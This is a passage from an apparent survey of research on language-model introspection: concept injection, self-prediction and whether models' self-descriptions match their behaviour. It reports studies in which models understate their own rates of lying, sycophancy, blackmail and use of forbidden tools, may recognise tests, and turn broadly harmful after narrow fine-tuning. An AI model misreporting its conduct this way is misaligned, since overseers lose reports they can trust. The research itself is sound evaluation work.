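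These results count against the example in two ways. The causal standard requires accurate reports, and a model that does no better than chance can't reliably provide them. Even a model that judged well from style would have no advantage over another reader of the same sentence. The original Gemini models were no longer available for the test. Comșa and Shanahan had picked 1.0 Pro because its writing varied more with temperature, so it may have been more accurate, but greater accuracy wouldn't have given it privileged access.

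A model could in principle have privileged access to its temperature. Improbable words are more common at high temperatures, so a model that could compare the words in its sentence with the probabilities it had given them would have information that a different model could only approximate. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the models do this.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in the strong sense suggested by phrases such as "introspective awareness". They also require *second-order computation*, meaning that the report must come from a representation of the model's own representations, such as "I produced this answer by guessing". A model uses its activations in every task, including classifying a film review as positive, but nobody concludes from this that it is introspecting. They also imagine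 a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. The rule might be very reliable, and someone who saw only the text couldn't match its accuracy, but it wouldn't monitor anything as a state of its own.

By this standard, the model that compares its words with their probabilities could still fall short. If a run of improbable words merely made "HIGH" more likely as the next word, the report would be a reflex. The model would need to represent something like "I am choosing words unusually freely" and answer on that basis. Both mechanisms could produce identical reports, so Singh and colleagues want experiments in which they would produce different answers, and evidence about the model's internal organisation.

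For an observer who wants to know what a model believes, the causal link matters most, because a report that doesn't depend on a belief can't be evidence of it. Privileged access determines whether asking the model about itself reveals anything the observer couldn't learn as easily another way. Second-order monitoring matters for claims about self-awareness, but a report can be good evidence without it, just as a thermometer reading can be good evidence of a fever.

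A self-report can be accurate without being caused by the state it describes. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, trained small models to report internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was at a particular word. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value while the model was running, the reports followed the new value no better than chance for neurons in late layers, at any word but the last. The models had learned to predict the neuron's activity from other signals that normally accompany it. Adding replaced values to the training fixed most of the problem. A belief is much harder to replace than the value of one neuron, so this check isn't yet available for most of the self-reports people care about.

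### Do models know their own grammar?

To test for privileged access, researchers need a state they can measure directly and an outsider that closely resembles the model. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) used grammar. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table", and measured each model's preference in two ways.

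The direct measure is log P(S₁) − log P(S₂), where P(S) is the probability that the model assigns to sentence S. It shows which sentence the model is more likely to write, and by how much. For the other measure, the researchers asked the model which sentence was better or whether a sentence was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of the possible answers. When a question showed both sentences, they asked it in both orders so that any bias towards answering "1" would cancel out.

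A model with privileged access should give answers that match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. But this could also happen because the other model was trained very differently. The researchers therefore included very similar models, such as versions of one model trained from different random starting weights, and tested whether a model's answers matched its own probabilities better than the similarity between models would predict.

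They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters on 1,048 pairs, and looked for introspection in the 294 pairs on which the models disagreed enough to be informative. Every model beat chance on both measures, so the models evidently understood the questions. But the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, and a model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model. A second experiment, on which of two words better continues a text, gave the same result even for random strings of words, where there was no correct answer that could make the models agree.

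Song and colleagues conclude that a model's answers about grammar reflect real knowledge, but not the same knowledge it uses to write. Because they controlled for similarity between models, their evidence is stronger than a simple comparison of two models. The result is also a reason for caution about *Looking Inward* (2024). *Looking Inward* reported that models trained to predict their own behaviour do so better than other models can. However, Song and colleagues tested no closed commercial models and did not train their models in self-report, and they accept that other settings might produce evidence of introspection. They also studied the probabilities of sentences, which are further from what people would call a belief than the claim that a clinic is closed.

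### Adding a concept to the activations

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, planted the state that the model was supposed to report. He calls the method, which dates from 2025, *concept injection*. To obtain a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about dust" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. On some trials, he added the pattern to the model's activations while it read the question and replied.

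Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend causally on the state it describes, and this dependence must run inside the model, not through text the model has already written. This last condition excludes the temperature example. He also wants the model to represent the state as its own before reporting it, though he admits that he can't show this directly. His yes-or-no question tries to test for it indirectly. If researchers stimulate the neurons that make a model say "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and then add "love" only because the stimulation makes that word more likely. To say that it notices something unusual, it has to do more than produce the stimulated word.

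In Lindsey's main test, a model succeeded if its reply was coherent, reported an injected thought before naming it, and named it correctly. Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when Lindsey injected the pattern at the best strength, about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, Lindsey injected "ocean" and the model denied noticing anything, but added that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed.

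Lindsey tested two other explanations for the model's reports. One is that the injections just made the model more likely to say yes. He injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose normal answer was no, and found no increase in affirmative answers. The other is that the injection made the model more likely to mention a concept such as dust, and claiming to detect a thought allowed it to do so. He therefore tried a version in which a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept, and Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

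Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell if its own output was intentional. He put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of the conversation and asked about it on the next turn. The model called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the model's activations from just before the word appeared, it called the word intentional. The model's answer apparently depended on its earlier internal state, not just on the transcript. But the experiment also shows that altering that state can make the model call a word intentional when it didn't choose it.

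Concept injection provides the causal link that the poem lacked. It also gives the model information that a reader of the prompt doesn't have, because the prompt is the same with and without an injection. However, the 20% success rate was measured in an artificial situation, with a prompt that tells the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept.

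### Noticing that something is wrong without knowing what

A model that detects an injection may be recognising the concept or only noticing that something is odd. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Neither reported an injection when there was none. Among its coherent replies, Qwen detected between 4% and 54% of injections, depending on the layer, but named the right concept at most 14% of the time.

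Of the wrong concepts that Qwen named, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. The models' other wrong answers also tended to be concrete, common and pleasant things. Partial access to the injected concept should have produced near misses instead, such as "sea" for "ocean". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is *content-agnostic*, meaning that the models detect that something is unusual but have no reliable access to what it is. On this view, when they name the right concept, it is because the injection keeps making them more likely to talk about it.

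To test whether detection and identification are separate, they replaced the model's "Ok" reply to the instructions with the name of the concept they were about to inject. At the layer where this hint helped Qwen most, correct identification rose from 6% to 24%. Detection rose by at most about 11 percentage points at any layer, and there were still no false alarms without an injection. The hint therefore helped the model guess the injected concept much more than it helped the model detect an injection.

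Lederman and Mahowald also found that the models were more suggestible than Lindsey's controls indicated. At many layers, an injection made Qwen as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. Even at a setting where it reported injections in itself more often than in another model, it reported feeling as if it had hands 29% of the time, and that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow 16% of the time. It detected its own injections more often than that, so some of the effect remains, but a raw detection rate clearly overstates it.

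Some evidence suggests that models can also access the content. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. By default, the model answered that nothing had happened, although its middle layers showed clear signs of detection that faded towards the output. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts had been injected rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.2 bits, so the answers carried some information about the content but were far from reliable. Lederman and Mahowald object that the method doesn't clearly separate recognising a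 concept from being more inclined to mention it.

Singh and colleagues question whether the models detect injections specifically, because in Lindsey's design "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They added trials without an injection in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often called these injections too. When the researchers offered "a manipulation of the text" as a third answer, Llama mostly chose "injection" and performed near chance, while Qwen tended to report no manipulation.

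This is good evidence against the claim that these models can tell when someone has interfered with their activations, but weaker evidence against introspection in general. A prompt about an obsession also changes a model's internal state, so a model that reports an unusual state on those trials may be right about the state and wrong only about its origin. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a genuine monitor of internal states could make this mistake. They couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

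Training can raise the scores. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa in which light fine-tuning raised detection to as much as 95.5%, and identification to 71.2%, on concepts the model had not seen in training. This may mean models have a capacity they seldom use. Singh and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may instead create a mechanism for this one task. If so, we could infer little from the improvement about the same model's reports of its beliefs.

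### Trying to change a hidden score

If models had good access to their internal states, they might also be able to control them. In human neurofeedback, a person watches a circle whose size depends on her brain activity and learns to enlarge it by trial and error. Ji-An and colleagues gave language models a similar task. They showed each model sentences labelled according to a probe's reading of the model's activations, then asked it to write a new sentence that would get a particular label. The models could do this, but if the sentences with one label all describe kind acts, a model can succeed by writing about kindness, without monitoring its activations.

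Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, ruled out this shortcut by requiring the model to write the same sentence on all 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score from 0 to 100, which it had to raise without knowing what it measured. The score came from a probe for a property such as positive sentiment. Some sessions rewarded positive activations, some rewarded negative ones, and some gave random scores. A model in control of its activations would move them in opposite directions in the first two kinds of session. In the middle layer, sentiment readings drifted upwards in all three kinds. Across four open models and three datasets, a few effects of the feedback were statistically significant, but small and inconsistent.

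The probes were right only 73% of the time on average, so the score was noisy. Failing to control a state also doesn't prove that one can't report it. People know when they are hungry, for example, but can't stop being hungry at will. The models in Lindsey's study did show some control when the instruction named the target. While copying out an unrelated sentence, they represented "aquariums" more strongly when told to think about aquariums than when told not to. So models can follow an instruction about what to represent, but there is little sign that they can work out from a score alone which internal quantity to change.

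Singh and colleagues found a similar shortcut in an experiment about belief. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had given models text that contradicted a fact the models knew, such as text naming Rome as the capital of France. They measured from the activations how strongly the model favoured each answer, sorted the results into three bands, and asked the model to predict the band from examples. Llama 3 70B predicted the band for the true answer correctly 46% of the time. A simple probe was right 50% of the time, although it received only the model's initial codes for "France" and "Rome" and no sign that the text contained an error. The model may therefore have been responding to something like how common the names are, rather than examining its belief.

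### Answering a question about belief by thinking about the world

These experiments test whether models can inspect their own workings, but people often report a belief without inspecting theirs. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the same things as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. You think about armies and alliances rather than your own mind. Philosophers call this feature of belief *transparency*, because you look through the question about yourself to the question about the world.

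A model could use the same procedure. When a patient asks whether it believes that the clinic is closed on Fridays, the model considers whether it is, concludes that it is, and puts "I believe that" in front of the answer. If the model has a belief about this, and that belief determines its conclusion, the report is correct and depends on the state it describes. This satisfies the causal standard without the model examining its own states. It doesn't satisfy the demand for second-order computation, but Singh and colleagues explicitly direct their criticism at claims of a dedicated inner monitor, not at accounts of self-knowledge like this one.

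Transparency therefore answers the objection that models can't know what they believe because they can't inspect their activations. A model could fail every test of grammar, injection and neurofeedback and still report its beliefs correctly. But its reports would not give an observer privileged access in Song and colleagues' sense. The observer could learn just as much, with the same effort, by asking "Is the clinic closed on Fridays?", so "I believe that the clinic is closed" is no better evidence of the model's belief than "The clinic is closed".

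Models may not actually answer this way. A developer may have trained a model to say that it is only a program and has no beliefs, and the model would then repeat this without considering the clinic. Zheng and colleagues' finding that models treat Moore's paradox as a fact about sentences also raises doubt, because a speaker who followed Evans's procedure would never conclude "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Researchers could check by giving a model evidence that reverses its answer about the clinic, then asking about the clinic and about its belief in separate context windows. If only the answer about the clinic changes, the model is not using Evans's procedure to report its belief.

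Researchers can also look for a shared cause inside the model. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make choices for fictitious characters, such as which washing machine to buy, and asked them in a separate context to describe the preferences behind those choices. They compared which parts of the trained component mattered for each task. On a scale where 1 means an identical pattern, the similarity averaged 0.34 in models that gave accurate descriptions and 0.08 in models that didn't. The study concerns preferences, but the same comparison between "Is p true?" and "Do you believe p?" would show whether the two answers share a source.

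Other objections remain even if a model follows the procedure perfectly. The clinic's model could report its belief sincerely and still offer Friday appointments, because the procedure draws on whatever produces its answers to direct questions, which may not be what guides its bookings. If the model tends to agree with users, it will agree with one who says the clinic is closed and then report believing it. Considering a question can also create an opinion the model didn't have before. A model that works out an answer about cobalt on the spot, and might give a different one on the next run, can truthfully report only what it has just concluded.

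Transparency also covers only reports about what the model takes to be true. "How sure are you?" can become "How likely is it?", though this doesn't settle whether the resulting number is a good measurement. Most other questions about the self can't be turned into questions about the world. Considering Dana's silence may let a model playing Werewolf determine whether she is the werewolf, but not what made it accuse her or whether it will maintain the accusation when the other players object.

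## Whether models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour

In the Werewolf game, the model's statement that it doesn't yield to pressure is a prediction about its own behaviour. Researchers can test this prediction by having the other players object to its accusations in a hundred games and counting how often it drops them.

In simple comparisons, models' self-descriptions have matched outside evidence poorly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' self-descriptions with human ratings. Every model denied being deferential. Across nine of the models, self-descriptions were unrelated or inversely related to the human ratings on every trait except verbosity.

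A match between a model's self-description and its behaviour does not by itself show that the model has special access to itself. Suppose a model accurately predicts that it will abandon correct answers more often in law than in arithmetic when a user objects. If nearly all chat models behave this way, someone who had never used this one could have made the same prediction. The model may have relied on what it has read about chatbots, or on common sense about which subjects leave room for doubt. To test whether it has knowledge specific to itself, researchers need a *comparison predictor*, which makes the same prediction without any access the model may have to itself. The model's accuracy can be evidence of such access only if it exceeds the comparison predictor's.

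### A model against its imitator

In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues compared a model's predictions of its own behaviour with a second model's predictions. They recorded how Llama 3.1 70B responded to thousands of short prompts, then fine-tuned it to answer questions about those responses, such as what the second character would be or whether it would choose the option that brings more wealth. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of examples of Llama's behaviour. Both models then predicted Llama's responses to held-out sets of prompts without writing out any reasoning.

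Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. When the two swapped roles, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%, which rules out the possibility that one model was simply better at predicting. More training data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35%. Before they were trained to make these predictions, however, the models predicted themselves about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. The experiment therefore shows what models can learn to do, but gives little support to the self-descriptions of an ordinary chat model.

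A second experiment tested whether the trained model had merely memorised facts about itself. Binder and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o again, without further training in self-prediction, on 1,000 responses written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed how it answered many other prompts. Where its behaviour had changed, it predicted its new answer 35.4% of the time and its old one 21.7%. A model that relied on memorised facts would have favoured the old answers.

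They suggest that the models succeed by *self-simulation*. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", a model might compute "Fuji" and then read off the "u". This is close to Evans's procedure, since the model finds out what it would answer by starting to answer. Self-simulation would also explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, because a model can't compute a whole review before producing its first word. Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation involves privileged access but not second-order computation. Lindsey similarly attributes the advantage to a model's access to its own learned abstractions and sees no evidence that it is aware of how it processes them.

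Self-simulation is less useful for a claim such as "I don't bow to pressure", because the model would have to work out its first answer, simulate the objection and then work out its reply. Binder and colleagues trained Llama and GPT-4o to predict whether Llama would switch its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?". Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Both did much better than guessing, but Llama was no better than GPT-4o at predicting Llama's behaviour.

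Later results are mixed. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to judge claims about how they would behave if a prompt were different. It also trained each model to judge claims about the other, and each did this as well as the other judged claims about itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanations of its own answers helped a separate predictor predict its behaviour. These explanations helped more than ones written by outside models that had seen only its inputs and outputs, even when the outside models were stronger. Some of the advantage may come from access to a private reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models, which have no such trace, showed it too.

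That is good evidence that a model's explanations contain information about the model. But they could contain it even if the model doesn't inspect its internal states. The considerations a model mentions when explaining an answer are likely to be the ones that sway it in similar cases, just as a person's choice of arguments reveals something about her even if she describes herself poorly.

### Answers that would fit any assistant

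Developers mostly want to know about broader tendencies, such as how often a model would lie under pressure. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied these tendencies with nine behavioural tests, including tests for demographic bias, sycophancy, lying and blackmail. They tested six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), each with and without reasoning.

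Each test measures how often a model behaves in a certain way under a range of conditions. In the sycophancy test, the conditions are academic subjects, and the measured rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when a user insists on another. The main score is the correlation between the model's predicted rates and the measured ones. A correlation of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with behaviour. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon its answer 0% of the time in every subject, which scores zero because it doesn't identify where the model is more likely to give way.

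To separate model-specific behaviour from shared behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar averaged the other models' measured rates in each condition. Let r be the correlation between this average and the model's own rates, and let c be the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach given the measurement noise. They estimated the share of reliable variation that is specific to the model as 1 − (r/c)². If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, for example, the share is about 56%. The share was about 4% on a test of knowledge, because models found largely the same subjects difficult, and about 97% on a test in which a customer presses an airline's AI agent to break company policy. A model that can't predict itself could therefore be missing much more about its own distinctive behaviour on the airline test than on the knowledge test. These shares are upper limits, since some of the variation may be impossible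 for any model to report.

They then asked each model about itself and about "capable AI agents in general", and also used the other models' answers about themselves to predict it. The average correlations with the model's actual behaviour were:

| What the models saw | Its answers about itself | Its answers about AI agents in general | Other models' answers about themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
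| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

The average of the other models' measured behaviour, which requires asking the model nothing, reached 0.53. Seeing the test questions improved a model's predictions of itself, but its answers about AI agents in general were at least as accurate. Across the tests, when a model could see the questions, its answers about itself correlated with its own behaviour at 0.27 and with other models' behaviour at 0.25. If a model were describing itself in particular, the first correlation should be clearly higher.

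Models also showed no advantage in predicting their own behaviour from records of it. When a model saw some of its own measured rates and predicted the rest, its predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the measured rates. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as an outside analyst, reached 0.28 with the same record. Claude may be better at interpreting such records, which could explain part of the difference, so Blandfort and Pawar also had six models read one another's records. On average, the models predicted no better from their own records than from another model's.

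After accounting for what the other models' behaviour predicts, a model's answers about the exact questions still added a small amount of information, mostly on demographic bias and sycophancy. This could reflect a little self-knowledge, or the models could have noticed something in the questions that the other models' average behaviour didn't capture. On the airline test, where there was most to know, the correlation was only 0.11 for a model's answers about itself, compared with 0.24 for other models' answers. But the models saw only the opening of each episode and had to predict how a long exchange would end, and the correlations are based on seven conditions.

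The frontier models' self-reports were not significantly better than the smaller models'. The estimated difference was 0.02, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a moderate improvement remains possible. In some tests, several frontier models never misbehaved, which left no variation to predict. These models may be very safe, or may have recognised that they were being tested.

### The self-flattering bias

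Models made clearly more favourable predictions for themselves than for AI agents in general. In the six tests where a high rate is harmful, the rates they predicted for themselves were about 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description and 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On the knowledge test, where a high rate is good, they predicted a higher rate for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results. However, they had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate the measured rates, and this held in all eight tests the prediction covered.

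The understatement was largest on PropensityBench, which measures whether an agent under escalating pressure uses a tool it has been told not to use. When given a description of the situation, the models said they would essentially never use the tool, which understated the actual rate by 42 points on average. Blandfort and Pawar also tried a survey technique for embarrassing questions, in which respondents say only how many of the behaviours on a list they would engage in, but it recovered no useful information. Blandfort and Pawar can't say for certain whether the models don't know how they behave or won't admit it.

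The models' replies suggest a less sinister explanation. A model asked "Would you?" tends to state a policy, such as "I would not", and put the rate at exactly zero, but it estimates a frequency when asked about a typical AI assistant. In a follow-up experiment on the exact test questions, 27% of paired answers combined a zero for the model itself with a higher number for AI agents in general, and only 3% showed the reverse. On this reading, "I don't bow to pressure" is more like a promise than a forecast. An observer who wants a forecast would do better to ask how often a capable AI assistant would give way, though the answer won't show whether that model gives way less often than most.

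Blandfort and Pawar also tried to teach four models about themselves by fine-tuning them on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting their behaviour on the kind of question they had practised, but the fine-tuning also changed that behaviour. Llama's behaviour changed about five times as much as Gemma's, so its new self-description partly described how it had behaved before the fine-tuning. On the demographic bias test, training each of the four models on its own rates improved its self-reports by more than the shift in its behaviour towards that of other models could explain. When they trained Llama with the method from *Looking Inward* instead, its self-reports improved only because its behaviour had become more typical. None of the training produced gains that carried over broadly to other tests.

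Their explanation is that the computation that produces a reply already represents the reply's second character, so training can teach a model to report it. No single computation represents how often the model gives way across hundreds of conversations. The model can learn that rate as a fact about itself, but it can't work it out by simulating one response. They didn't test this interpretation directly, but it fits the failures on long outputs and sycophancy in *Looking Inward*.

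### When a comparison hides private information

A strong comparison predictor can also make a model's self-knowledge look absent. Suppose two models each have private information about whether they will answer a question correctly, but they nearly always succeed and fail on the same questions. Each model's information will then also predict the other's success, so neither will appear to have an advantage in predicting its own.

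In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on a model's own activations and others on the activations of different models, all to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. Across all the questions, the probe trained on the model's own activations had no consistent advantage. But the models succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. Where one succeeded and another failed, that probe predicted the first model's success about 5% better on factual questions but no better on mathematical ones.

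The result came from probes, so it shows that private information exists but not that a model can express it in a self-report. It is still a reason to test self-reports where models behave differently. Blandfort and Pawar partly address this concern by measuring how much behaviour is specific to each model. Another solution is to give a model a tendency that no other model has, so the model can't answer from general knowledge.

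### Preferences chosen at random

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. For each character, the researchers drew five weights at random between −100 and +100. The character always chose the option with the higher score Σwᵢxᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on attribute i and xᵢ is the option's value on it. With weights of 80 for natural light and 20 for quiet, a flat rated 0.9 for light and 0.2 for quiet scores 76, so it is chosen over a flat rated 0.4 for light and 1.0 for quiet, which scores 52.

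The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character without showing them the weights. They then used logistic regression on 50 new choices per character to estimate the weights the models had adopted. These estimates correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the smaller model. In separate context windows, the models reported how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reports correlated with the estimated weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model, so GPT-4o's reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in its weights. Reports from the original models, without the training, correlated with those same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

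Comparison with the original models' predictions rules out common sense as an explanation, since nothing about Macbeth implies that he likes low ceilings. The separate context windows prevent the models from inferring their preferences from their earlier choices. But training on the choices may also have taught the models how to describe them, as Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge, and they leave open whether the models introspected. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if the models detected the weights they were using as they compared two flats, or if they only recalled a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings" that they had stored while learning his choices.

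Further training on accurate reports for half of the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also raised the correlations for 100 new characters, for whom the models had no planted preferences, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini. The training clearly taught something more general than a list of answers. But common sense could again explain the accuracy of reports about the new characters. The models' choices for Jean Valjean reflect their ideas about what he would like, so another model with similar ideas might describe those choices just as well.

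Researchers could test for privileged access by using a second model for comparison, as in *Looking Inward*. They could show it the same choices as facts about somebody else and ask it for the weights. If its reports were just as accurate, the first model's accuracy would give no reason to think it had privileged access. Researchers could also change the planted weights by some means other than further examples, such as altering the activations, and see whether the reports change to match. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau later found that models with accurate reports use some of the same trained components to choose and to describe how they choose. This favours a shared source over the models having learned the two tasks separately, but it doesn't show that they monitor that source while they choose.

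### Trained risk-taking and misbehaviour

*Tell me about yourself* (Jan Betley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method of training a tendency into a model and then asking the model about it. According to Plunkett and colleagues, Betley's team fine-tuned models on examples of risk-seeking or risk-averse behaviour, then asked them about their attitude to risk with no examples in the context window. The models described their new tendencies with significant accuracy. They weren't repeating a sentence such as "GPT-4o is risk-seeking", because the training data contained none. But Plunkett and colleagues point out that training a model to take risks may also train it to call itself a risk-taker.

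*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) shows that a rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind of low-rank change to a network's weights, is enough to produce this effect. The adapter replaces a table of weights W with W + uvᵀ, where u and v are lists of numbers. Adding one fixed vector to the model's activations can also recover the full effect. These results make it more plausible that a push in one direction makes both the risky option and the word "bold" more likely. The self-description would then be correct without the model having examined its choices. It would meet the causal standard for introspection only if it depended on the tendency itself, and not merely on the training that produced both.

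Self-reports of this kind can still be useful. Some models become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models described themselves as more harmful, and that their self-descriptions shifted back after further training corrected their behaviour. The effect was strong in models trained on trivia but weaker and less consistent in those trained on code.

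This finding is compatible with the flattering bias because the two concern different comparisons. If a model always understates its harmfulness by 15 points, its answers are wrong at every stage of training, but the change in its answers between two stages can still be accurate. A developer could therefore treat a sudden change in a model's self-description as a reason to investigate. A reassuring answer from a model asked only once would be much weaker evidence.

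### Training on reactions and looking for the belief

In all these experiments, researchers trained behaviour and then checked the models' self-descriptions. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, largely did the reverse, training models on first-person remarks and looking for effects on their behaviour. They started from the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's theory that a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes how a person reacts, what they notice and whether they try.

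The researchers chose six beliefs about oneself: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. For each belief, they had GPT-4o write about 340 brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the perspective of someone who held it. The reactions almost never named the belief. They trained ten open models on the reactions for one belief at a time, then gave them a questionnaire of 96 situations, each with six possible replies. They counted the reply with the highest average log-probability per token as the model's choice, without having the model write an answer.

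The analysis used only kinds of question that the training hadn't covered, such as how a person explains an event or copes with it. After training, models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, from a baseline of about 17%. A general shift towards gloomy or cheerful replies didn't explain the increase, because among replies with the same tone as the trained belief, the models chose the matching one about half the time, compared with a third by chance.

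The models' behaviour changed too. Models trained to react like someone who feels incapable said "I don't know" more often than those trained on the opposite belief. On factual questions that both could answer correctly when "I don't know" wasn't an option, the "incapable" models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often. Models trained to react like someone who feels worthless were less likely to state a need of their own. The belief in being unlovable had no clear effect of its own on behaviour. Describing the belief in the prompt also reproduced the behavioural effects in most of the cases the researchers tested.

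When the models said "I don't know", they were reporting on themselves, and the report was wrong. They had the knowledge, but training on unrelated remarks had made them more likely to deny it. If they had also called themselves incapable, that description would have matched their behaviour, because after the training they gave up on questions they could answer. The match would not have shown that they had examined their abilities. Training a model on how a character talks can also make it act like that character, so its self-description can match its behaviour because both come from the same training.

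It is also doubtful that the models acquired a belief specifically about themselves. Wu and colleagues trained some models on the same sentences presented as the thoughts of a man called Sam, and these models still showed about three-quarters or more of the shift on the questionnaire. Judgements about Jordan, who did not appear in the training, changed almost as much as the models' judgements about themselves or Sam. The models may have learned a view of people in general, which they applied only slightly more strongly to the person whose reactions they were trained on. This complicates the proposed comparison for planted preferences, since a model that learns somebody else's choices may start to share them.

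Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses that matches the predictions of Beck's theory, and they didn't test how their models respond to contrary evidence. That test matters on both Schwitzgebel's account of belief and Friedman and Duede's. Researchers could take a model trained to respond as if it were incapable, show it that it has just answered twenty questions correctly, and see whether it still says "I don't know" to the next one.

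## Inferring degrees of belief from choices

An observer who distrusts a model's descriptions of itself can study its choices instead, as economists do with people. But a choice depends on what the agent wants as well as on what it believes, and more data can't remove this difficulty.

### Belief and desire in the same vote

The earlier rule for voting against Dana, p > c/(b + c), compares her probability of being the werewolf with the benefit b of catching a werewolf and the harm c of losing a villager. It can also be written as

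ln(p/(1 − p)) + ln(b/c) > 0.

The first term depends only on the model's belief and the second only on its preferences, but the vote depends on their sum. A model that puts the chance that Dana is the werewolf at 70%, but gives three times as much weight to losing a villager as to catching the werewolf, will spare her. A second model that puts the chance at 44% and weighs the two equally will also spare her. If the second model's odds for every player are a third of the first's, the two models will vote the same way in every game. The *identification problem* is that an observer cannot distinguish two such models by their votes, however many games they play.

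One solution is to keep the prize the same. An observer can offer the model ten points if Dana is the werewolf, or ten points if a random number between 1 and 100 is 60 or lower. If the model picks the first option, it presumably thinks there is more than a 60% chance that she is the werewolf, whatever ten points are worth to it. The observer can narrow down the degree of belief by varying the cut-off. Wilder cites a general result of this kind by the statistician Leonard Savage, which shows that an agent with sufficiently coherent preferences must act as if it were maximising expected value under some set of probabilities. An observer can call those probabilities the agent's beliefs. But the method assumes that the model wants points and wants them equally whether or not Dana is the werewolf.

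Smolin and Wilder state the payoffs in the prompt and measure how closely the model follows them. Yamin and colleagues assume no particular payoffs and ask whether any sensible payoffs would make what a model does consistent with what it says.

Inferring beliefs from choices requires some assumption about preferences because, as Wilder points out, sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour. A medical model might screen one patient and not another simply because it prefers to screen the first, and we could not then infer from its choices who it thinks is ill. Yamin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the value of an action depends only on the action and on whether the patient has the disease.

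### Sixteen questions about one case

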